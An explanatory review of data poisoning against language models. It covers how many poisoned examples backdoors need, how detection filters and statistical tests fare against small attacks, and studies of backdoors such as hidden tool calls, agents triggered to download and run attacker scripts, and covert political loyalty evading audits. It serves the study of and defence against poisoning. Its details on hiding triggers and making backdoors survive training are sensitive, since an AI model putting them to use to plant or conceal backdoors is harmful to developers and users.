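# How Little Data Poisoning Can Be Detected: Filters, Classifiers and Statistical Tests Against Small-Budget Attacks

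## What data poisoning is and what it means to detect it

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Training data are the examples used to set a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model is usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the public web. In fine-tuning, its developers train it further on a much smaller collection of examples, often questions paired with good answers. Outsiders can influence the data used in both stages because anyone can publish a page that a web crawler later collects, and developers often gather fine-tuning examples from contractors or the public.

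Data poisoning is older than language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. NIST groups attacks by their effect. Some reduce a model's overall performance, and ordinary accuracy tests usually expose them. Others change the model's output on a few chosen inputs. A third group plants a backdoor, behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a hidden condition. The word, phrase, style or topic that meets the condition is called the trigger.

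The rest of this section uses a harmless example. A small company fine-tunes a recipe assistant on questions and answers that its customers send in. A prankster wants the assistant to recommend nutmeg whenever somebody asks about a picnic, and submits thirty picnic questions with nutmeg in every answer. If the prank works, the assistant recommends nutmeg for picnics and answers questions about other foods, such as soup and bread, exactly as before. The trigger is a topic, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of picnic questions in a test that draw the nutmeg answer. The company's tests may contain hardly any picnic questions, in which case the results will look normal.

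In each of the thirty answers, the prankster could reply to a question about soggy sandwiches with "nutmeg", which any reader would find odd, or suggest a perfectly good potato salad with a pinch of nutmeg in it. The potato salad is clean-label poison, a poisoned example whose label or answer looks correct for its input. The term comes from classifiers, where every training input carries a label such as "spam" or "not spam". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard of whether a human labeller would have given the same label. Sometimes the attacker has to use clean-label poison because someone else assigns the labels. For instance, people can send malicious files to a threat-intelligence service, but the service labels them with antivirus software. Clean-label examples are less conspicuous, but according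 to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than those with wrong labels.

### Counting the poison

The poison budget is how much the attacker may change. It has four common measures: the number of examples, the number of tokens, the share of the training data, and the size of the edit to each example. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers have used "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small fraction of the data. These properties are different, since one page of gibberish is a tiny fraction of a corpus but very easy to spot.

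The same attack looks very different under each of the first three counts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total, about the length of several novels. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. For their smallest, with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. An attacker who has to write the documents does the same work in both cases. Earlier experiments instead fixed the share, for example at 0.1%, which makes an attack on a large model look far less practical, because 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

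In fine-tuning, fewer poisoned examples can make up a much larger share of the training data. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. That is a tenth of the number of documents above but about 4% of the training set, a share tens of thousands of times larger.

Edit size matters when the attacker modifies existing examples instead of writing new ones. This measure is most common in work on images, where it limits how much each pixel's value may change. An attack can have a small budget by this measure even if it poisons the whole dataset. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe an attack that alters every image to make the dataset useless for training, limited only by how much each image may change. They also warn that many attacks at the time allowed edits large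 enough to visibly damage the images, which makes it harder to call such poison clean-label.

A budget therefore needs a stated unit, either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. The number is the better measure of the attacker's effort, while the share largely determines the mix of true and false alarms a defender sees, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Four questions a detector might answer

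Suppose the recipe company hears a rumour about the nutmeg prank. It could examine each submission on its own and decide whether it is poisoned, which is called per-example detection. With clean-label poison, the prankster's potato salad recipe may be identical to an honest nutmeg lover's, and then no amount of computation can tell them apart. The prankster's recipe is poison because of who sent it, why, and how many others like it were sent, and the text of the recipe doesn't include any of this information.

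The company could ask instead whether the dataset as a whole is poisoned. Dataset-level detection tests whether a collection departs from what clean data would look like. Thirty picnic recipes with nutmeg may be a strange collection even if each one is unremarkable, so the test can succeed without identifying a single poisoned recipe. Conversely, a filter can flag individual examples when the dataset is clean. Many filters rank examples by suspicion and remove the highest-ranked ones, even if none are poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for collections of images and text, includes a test on data with no injected poison, where every removal is a mistake. The filter's selection rules did not reliably abstain from removing examples. A flag from such a filter is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

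Poisoned data do not always produce a poisoned model, so whether the trained model is poisoned is a separate question. Lelle trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise an existing model, to recognise malicious prompts. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of zero and 25 gave 100%. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, five examples gave 58%. A check of the data should flag those five examples in both cases, but a check for a working backdoor should flag only the larger model. A clean dataset does not guarantee a clean model either, since an attacker who controls the training procedure can plant a backdoor there, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a company that outsources its training may never see the data, and can then examine only the model.

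The last question arises after something has gone wrong. Customers complain about nutmeg, and the company wants to know which training examples caused the problem. NIST calls this work poison forensics. The search is easier in one important way, because the investigator knows the behaviour and perhaps the trigger. A text search for picnics and nutmeg takes seconds, although it will also return some harmless recipes. Where the link is less obvious, investigators can try to estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. Goldblum and colleagues discuss one such method, influence functions, and caution that it does not estimate this well in modern deep networks.

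Success on one of these questions is weak evidence of success on the others, so a detection rate is meaningful only if the reader knows whether it counts examples, datasets or models.

### True positives, false positives and AUROC

Most detectors give each example a score, and the defender flags every example above some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned examples flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples flagged. If the company has 3,000 clean recipes and 30 from the prankster, and it flags 27 of the prankster's and 30 of the clean ones, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 1%.

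Lowering the threshold raises both rates. An ROC curve plots one rate against the other over all thresholds. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead anyone who wants to use one because it includes thresholds that no defender would choose, such as those that discard half the clean data. If the scores of clean and poisoned examples follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of the poison at an FPR of 1%, but only about 8% at an FPR of 0.01%. Whether an AUROC of 0.95 is good enough therefore depends on how many false alarms the defender can tolerate.

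Guarantees can also cover only one kind of error. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves an upper bound on how often its test misses poison, but its evidence on false alarms comes from experiments. Defenders also usually need some examples known to be clean to set a threshold, and *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) observed that many defences assumed such a set was available. In its experiments, a single poisoned example in the supposedly clean set made one detector perform worse than a random baseline.

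### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a pretraining corpus holds 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Under the bell-curve assumption above, the filter's AUROC is about 0.995, which would look excellent in a results table. It flags 225 of the poisoned documents and leaves the other 25 in the corpus. It also flags 1% of the clean documents, about a million, so only about 0.02% of the documents it flags are poisoned.

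Before the check, the odds that a given document is poisoned are 1 to 400,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 here. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 4,400.

The table keeps the TPR at 90% and varies the other values. The numbers in the last row come from *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested filters on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples.

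| Data | FPR | Poison flagged | Clean flagged | Share of flags that are poison | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned in 100 million | 1% | 225 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 25 |
| 250 poisoned in 100 million | 0.01% | 225 | 10,000 | 2% | 25 |
| 250 poisoned in 100 million | 0.0001% | 225 | 100 | 69% | 25 |
| 100 poisoned with 5,040 benign | 1% | 90 | 50 | 64% | 10 |

With the same error rates, most flags are false in the first row and most are correct in the last. But the last row is hypothetical, and the filters the study actually ran on this mixture did much worse. Most configurations caught no poison, and the best one missed most of it.

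A small experiment shows the same decline with real data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, mixed conversations that trained a model to covertly favour one politician into ordinary chat data. They drew 100 conversations from each mixture and had an LLM judge (a language model prompted to decide whether a training example is suspicious) rate each one from 1 to 5. When poison made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. These counts are far too small to establish a rate, but they fall as the arithmetic predicts. Lamerton and Roger note that even one correct flag would be enough to start an investigation. That is true at the shares they tested, where a sample of 100 contains several poisoned conversations, but a sample of 100 from the corpus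 with 250 poisoned documents in 100 million would contain any poison only about once in 4,000 attempts.

Whether a million false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged document. If the pipeline simply drops it, the developer loses 1% of the clean corpus, which may be tolerable so long as the losses do not fall mainly on one language or subject. Nobody needs to know which of the discarded documents were poison. The filter succeeds if the 25 poisoned documents that remain are too few to plant the backdoor. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were too few, so the filter would probably have worked against that attack. But an attacker who expects the filter can send ten times as many documents and have 250 get through. A filter that catches 90% multiplies the number of documents the attacker needs by ten, and one that catches 99% multiplies it by a hundred.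 These multiples assume that the filter catches documents more or less independently. Poison written to a single pattern may be caught entirely or missed entirely, even by a filter with an average TPR of 90%.

Having people investigate every flag is impractical. At five minutes per document, a million flags would take one person about forty years of full-time work and would turn up 225 poisoned documents. Computer security has the same problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. The base-rate fallacy is looking at a low FPR and forgetting how rare the target is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a model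 for spotting malicious commands produced many more false alarms than its developers had expected. They still preferred extra alarms to missed attacks, with human analysts to sort them. That preference is sensible when the analysts can review every alarm. For half the flags in the example corpus to be poison, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 440,000 clean documents.

False alarms about models also do harm, because the usual response is to repair the model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied eight backdoor defences to image classifiers that had at most ten poisoned images in their training data and no working backdoor. Seven of the defences lowered accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the classifier.

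## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The 0.1% share in the previous section comes from a 2024 pretraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Some fine-tuning studies give counts instead. In 2023, Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an early language model, treat chosen phrases as negative. Neither result shows whether the count or the share matters, because testing this requires keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues, whose 250-document backdoor appeared in the previous section, ran that experiment.

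### A near-constant count

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

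The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because an increase that large meant the text was noticeably degraded.

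One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. This held even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar point in training, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same result for a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model from 2023 with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and added documents that make this switch. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. At every share, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on so far.

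The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data more widely. One trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total, and the number of poisoned examples again largely determined success. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

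The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant, but it does grow slightly with dataset size. In the formula the researchers fitted to the GPT-3.5 results, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so a dataset 100 times larger needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples for 80% success. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points. The number also depends on the developer's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. When the researchers raised it from the lowest setting they tried to the highest, the number of examples needed fell from 90 to 20.

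### Why the count might matter more than the share

Models learn from data in batches. After each batch, the training algorithm takes a gradient step, a small change to the parameters that reduces the model's error on that batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents fall into 250 different batches, the algorithm takes 250 such steps, however many clean batches lie between them. The clean batches do little to weaken the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

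An experiment on density supports this explanation. In the Pythia runs, the poisoned batches were 10%, 25% or 50% poison. The model needed more poisoned examples when the batches were denser, as expected if steps matter, because denser batches spread the same number of examples over fewer steps. In another run, about four batches made entirely of poison were enough to plant the backdoor. Those batches held some 4,000 examples, far more than 250, but the model trained on them for only four steps. The number of steps therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the researchers offer it as a hypothesis.

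Training on clean data gradually weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and continued pretraining for at least 1,700 steps, the attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that differed between poisoning schedules. The success rate fell further in fine-tuning, where training on 100,000 clean examples after all the poison brought it close to zero. An attacker therefore does better when the poison is spread throughout training, as it would be if a developer shuffled the data.

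A mathematical analysis gives another reason why shrinking the poisoned share may weaken an attack only slightly. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, moves each by a distance α in a fixed direction, and flips its label. The movement is the trigger, and α is its strength.

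If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary between the classes, the attack's success depends on πα², where π is the poisoned share of the data and α is the trigger's strength. If it can also learn a curved feature that responds to the trigger, success depends on πα⁴. An attacker who cuts π by a factor of 10,000 must make the trigger 100 times stronger in the first case, but only 10 times stronger in the second. Seddik and Seddik found the same ordering in small image classifiers. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs falls by an amount at most proportional to π², so a small attack barely affects an ordinary accuracy test.

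This analysis makes a near-constant count of poisoned examples less surprising, but it doesn't predict one. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formula requires poisoned examples to make up a fixed share of the corpus. Keeping the count constant in a corpus 20 times larger would require a trigger about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same kind of document at every size.

### Limits of the 250-document result

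Behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish or switching language can need more poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, to make an extra hidden tool call when a trigger was present. Across 161 training runs, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when these made up 49% of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with almost identical training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

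The number of poisoned examples determined whether the agent learned the hidden call, but their share of the data affected how often the call fired without the trigger. When clean examples at least equalled poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. A backdoor that fires without its trigger is much easier to notice, so an attacker has reason to keep the poisoned share below half. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their evidence that the share otherwise doesn't matter is weaker than that from the hundredfold comparison by Souly and colleagues.

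The gibberish documents were also easy to spot, but Souly and colleagues put them straight into the training data without filtering. According to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, earlier work mostly relied on established sources such as Wikipedia and ignored what happens to poison during data curation. They propose a way to estimate how much injected text survives web crawling and curation, and identify public discussion pages as a feasible route into a corpus. The figure of 250 therefore counts only documents that reach the training data, and an attacker may have to publish more.

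Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors survive later training. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the planted behaviour, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. A hundred such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%.

### Pretraining poison that survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poison could last through the whole process of building an agent (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out a user's request by running commands on the user's computer. They first fine-tuned each model on example answers, then trained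 it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

The poisoning was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in the user's own request. Of the two kinds of poisoned document, the stronger stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command, while the weaker imitated conversations in which an assistant issued the command.

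With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 sampled responses for 92.7% of prompts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Counting each response separately, the success rate was 50.9%, which estimates the chance that a single encounter with the trigger produces the command. With the rare string, the two rates were 10.5% and 1.8%.

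The backdoor was hard to see immediately after pretraining, when the 32-sample success rate for file paths averaged 30.2%. The rate rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests, and the two remaining training stages hardly changed it. The finished agents never issued the malicious command on ordinary shell requests without a trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one percentage point of those of clean models.

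Larger models were more vulnerable. With the same corpus and poison, the success rate for file paths was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These are averages over three seeds, and individual runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

In this corpus, 0.1% is roughly half a million short documents, which contain about 240 times as many tokens as the poison in the attack by Souly and colleagues. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues found a success rate of zero in every configuration they tested. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the largest agent issued the command in at least one of 32 responses for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string.

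These smaller experiments do not reveal whether count or share governs the attack. Three runs used 50,000 documents and the rare string, with a larger corpus for each larger model:

| Parameters | Corpus | Poison share | Success in any of 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

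The three rates are not similar, so the number of poisoned examples does not seem to be all that determines success. Their share of the data does not seem to be either, because the first rate is not the highest. But each row is a single run, and with 0.1% poison the results for the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% between seeds, so the differences could be mostly chance.

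Later training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples gave a success rate above 90%, but the backdoor stopped working after clean training on preference pairs. The subject of the clean data may explain why this result differs from that of Hu and colleagues. The backdoor in the 2026 paper produced harmful answers, which preference training for safety directly discourages, while the safety conversations that Hu and colleagues used had little to do with shell commands.

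### Clean data that strengthen the poison

So far, clean data have either had no effect on a backdoor or weakened it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can also make a backdoor possible. The name refers to the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

Their main experiment trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The researchers instructed the teacher to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier work had shown that such data can still pass a teacher's traits to a student that starts from the same model, an effect called subliminal learning.

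A student with 8 billion parameters never answered in German when trained only on 5,000 of these lists. Clarke and colleagues then trained a new student on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, which were written without the German instruction and for users with other names or no name. This student answered 72% of prompts from "Michael" in German and none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists gave a German answer rate of at most 4%.

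The likely reason is that every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so the poisoned examples alone don't show which of the two goes with German. Clean examples contain the same task without the name or German, so the two sets together indicate that German goes with the name.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a small regression model. With p poisoned examples and n clean ones, the part of the trait that appears under the trigger is

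L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)).

The similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks is q, which ranges from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how hard it is to make the model link the trait with the task, and c represents how hard it is to make it link the trait with the trigger. c is much larger because the trigger is a name, which is a small part of a prompt. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and they have no effect. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/p) however many clean examples there are, so the attacker still needs enough poisoned ones.

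The experiments show such a minimum. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave a success rate of 18%, and 1,500 gave 70%. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000, the success rate was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and returned to zero when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the peak was lower and came at a slightly higher poisoned share, so its position is uncertain. The formula also doesn't account for a smaller student model that learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data.

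A very small attack can still fail if there is too much clean data. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 cut the best success rates from 10–24% to 2% or less. At 200,000, there was only about one poisoned example for every three batches. Smaller batches also stopped the attack, even though they spread the poison over more gradient steps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that success depends on the number of steps that include poison, at least for a signal as faint as German hidden in lists of numbers.

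The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. In one test, the poison was bird names that went out of use after the 19th century, again with the name Michael as the trigger. Alone, 600 such examples led the 8-billion-parameter model to answer in a 19th-century manner at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples of bird names still in use raised the rate to 71.9%. Clarke and colleagues scored these answers with a lenient LLM judge, so the true rates are probably lower, but the increase is large. A small classifier of handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

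Testing data one source at a time can therefore miss an attack. A developer could fine-tune a trial model on a supplier's batch, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that batch with similar clean data. But the experiments fine-tuned small models, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining.

### When the share decides

When an attack has no trigger, more of the honest data works against it. Suppose the prankster from the previous section wants the recipe assistant to recommend nutmeg in every answer, not only for picnics. Every honest recipe without nutmeg now trains the assistant to leave it out, so the result depends on the balance between poisoned recipes and honest ones without nutmeg. With a picnic trigger, only the few honest picnic recipes counteract the attack.

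Subliminal learning without a trigger fits this account. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Clarke and colleagues, found that a trait almost stopped passing to the student when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. The other three quarters still came from the biased teacher, so a lack of poisoned examples is an unlikely explanation. Phantom Transfer, an attack covered in a later section, also depends on the share of poisoned data. Medical misinformation, covered with data filters, has to compete with accurate text on the same subjects.

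The presence of a trigger is not a perfect dividing line. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. The attack used a trigger but failed to produce a general backdoor when poison made up less than about 5% of the preference data. However, a threshold given as a share does not prove that the share is the cause, because 5% of a fixed-size dataset is also a fixed number of examples. Telling the two apart requires changing the amount of clean data.

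The poisoned share of the training data matters most directly when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

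The exponent a determines how much damage an attacker gives up by using less poison. Halder and colleagues prove that if training responds smoothly to contamination, a should generally be 2, so that half the poison does a quarter of the damage. To explain fractional exponents, they solve a simplified learning problem exactly. In its data, rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful signal, and q describes how quickly such examples become rarer as they become more extreme. The learner caps each example's influence at τ. Lowering τ limits the poison's influence but also loses signal from the rare examples, so the best cap depends on ε.

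The solution has two regimes:

- **Few examples per feature.** A single poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones for the feature it affects. The damage is the sum of a term proportional to τ⁻^q, from wasted clean signal, and a term proportional to ετ², from poison. With the best cap, it is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- **Many examples per feature.** Every feature has plenty of clean data to dilute the poison. The damage is the square of a sum, with one term proportional to τ^(1−q) and the other to ετ. With the best cap, it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

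For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage by a factor of 10 when the model has few examples per feature, and by a factor of 100 when it has many. For most values of q, a model with few examples per feature is more vulnerable to small amounts of poison.

Applying the theory to real language models requires further assumptions. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model that stops early has not yet learned from the weakest signals. In their account, the exponent for smaller language models starts near 1 and falls towards 0 during training, while for larger ones it rises above 1. They also warn that the observed law may not hold for very small shares, so it cannot be used to predict the damage from 250 documents in a large corpus. The theory covers general quality and does not address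 whether a backdoor works.

### A small campaign in the open

People can try to influence a model openly and within the rules. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia, a standard source of pretraining data. The volunteers had made 125 edits to 115 pages. Their additions were factual and followed Wikipedia's policies, so this was advocacy rather than an attack, but the number of texts is comparable to a small poison budget.

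One test used attribution methods, which estimate how strongly each training text affects a model's predictions, to compare 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, the edited sections made up 68% of the five most influential texts, compared with 52% for other questions about the same organisations and 50% expected by chance. A 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 118 edited sections had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal-welfare text, 32% lower than the 12.4 of a model fine-tuned on 118 unrelated passages.

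These results show that a model trained on the edits learns about their subject, as it might from almost any text on animal welfare. They are weak evidence of how much 125 edits would change a model trained on billions of documents, because the edits made up half or all of the data in each test. The study also measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. The campaign is still difficult for a defender because each edit is accurate and openly published, so a filter that looks for false or strange text has no basis for removing it.

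### Budgets compared

The table gives the budget at which each attack worked, or the closest available threshold. The success measures differ, so the table does not rank the attacks by difficulty.

| Goal | Training stage | Count | Share | What governs success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Count | Souly and colleagues |
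| Switch of language after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | 0.05% to 9% | Count | Souly and colleagues |
| Hidden tool call after a trigger | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 examples | About 24% to 56% | Count; the mix decides whether it stays hidden | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Malicious command after a trigger | Pretraining, then clean later training | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% of tokens | Not settled | Hu and colleagues |
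| German answers after a trigger, taught through number lists | Fine-tuning | 500 for a weak effect, 5,000 for a strong one | 0.5% and 5% | Minimum count, plus similar clean data | Clarke and colleagues |
| General backdoor through preference data | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Not reported here | About 5% | Reported as share; count not ruled out | Rando and Tramèr |
| Trait without a trigger, taught by a biased teacher | Fine-tuning | Not reported here | More than 75% | Share | Schrodi and colleagues |
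| Lower quality on clean text | Pretraining | No threshold | Damage grows as a power of the share | Share | Halder and colleagues |
| More attention to animal welfare | Fine-tuning, as a test | 118 sections | 50% to 100% | Not tested | Brazilek and colleagues |

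## How small a contamination a statistical test can see

An attacker may need about 250 poisoned documents whether the corpus is small or large, but those documents are harder to detect in a large one. For an idealised dataset, we can calculate exactly how much harder, and the result holds for every possible detector.

### A dataset as a mixture

Suppose that clean examples follow a probability distribution P and poisoned examples follow another distribution Q. A poisoned dataset then consists of n independent draws from the mixture

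(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where ε is the poisoned share. In a clean dataset, ε is zero. The defender has to decide between these two possibilities with a hypothesis test, a rule that sorts every possible dataset into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. TPR and FPR here count datasets, not examples.

A rule that ignores the data flags poisoned and clean datasets equally often, so TPR minus FPR measures how much better a test is than guessing. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Since "the test raises an alarm" is an event, TPR minus FPR cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned datasets. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) explains that the likelihood-ratio test, which flags a dataset that is more probable under the mixture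 than under P, reaches this limit. A defender would have to know P, Q and ε exactly to run this test, so it serves mainly as an upper bound on how well real detectors can perform.

Total variation is hard to compute for a million examples at once, but the chi-square divergence is easy. Let r(x) be the ratio of an example x's probability under Q to its probability under P. Then χ²(Q‖P) is the average of (r(x) − 1)² over clean data. It is zero when poison is distributed exactly like clean data, and it grows as poison concentrates where clean data are rare.

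Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, use this measure to study whether a model has trained on some of the questions in a benchmark. The same derivation works for poisoned data:

1. For a single example, the mixture is 1 + ε(r − 1) times as probable as P. Over clean data r − 1 averages zero, so the square of this ratio averages 1 + ε²χ²(Q‖P).
2. The examples are independent, so the averages multiply to (1 + ε²χ²(Q‖P))ⁿ. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-square divergence between the poisoned and clean datasets.
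3. Total variation distance is at most half the square root of the chi-square divergence, so TPR − FPR ≤ ½√((1 + ε²χ²(Q‖P))ⁿ − 1).

When nε²χ² is far below 1, the right-hand side is close to zero and no test does much better than guessing. More computing power cannot help, because the bound applies to every test. Shihab and colleagues prove a similar limit for a fixed number of contaminated examples, which is closer to the case of an attacker who inserts 250 documents.

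### Two hiding places for 250 examples

Take a dataset of 1,000,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, so that ε is 0.00025.

In the first case, the poison falls in a region that holds half of the clean data, such as all documents longer than the median, and looks like the clean examples there. The ratio r is 2 inside the region and 0 outside it, so χ² is 1 and nε²χ² is 0.0625. No test can then have a TPR more than about 0.13 above its FPR. For example, a test could count the examples in the region. In a clean dataset this count is about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. Swapping 250 random clean examples for poison raises the expected count by only 125, or a quarter of a standard deviation, because half of the examples removed were already in the region. With an FPR of 5%, this test has a TPR of about 8%.

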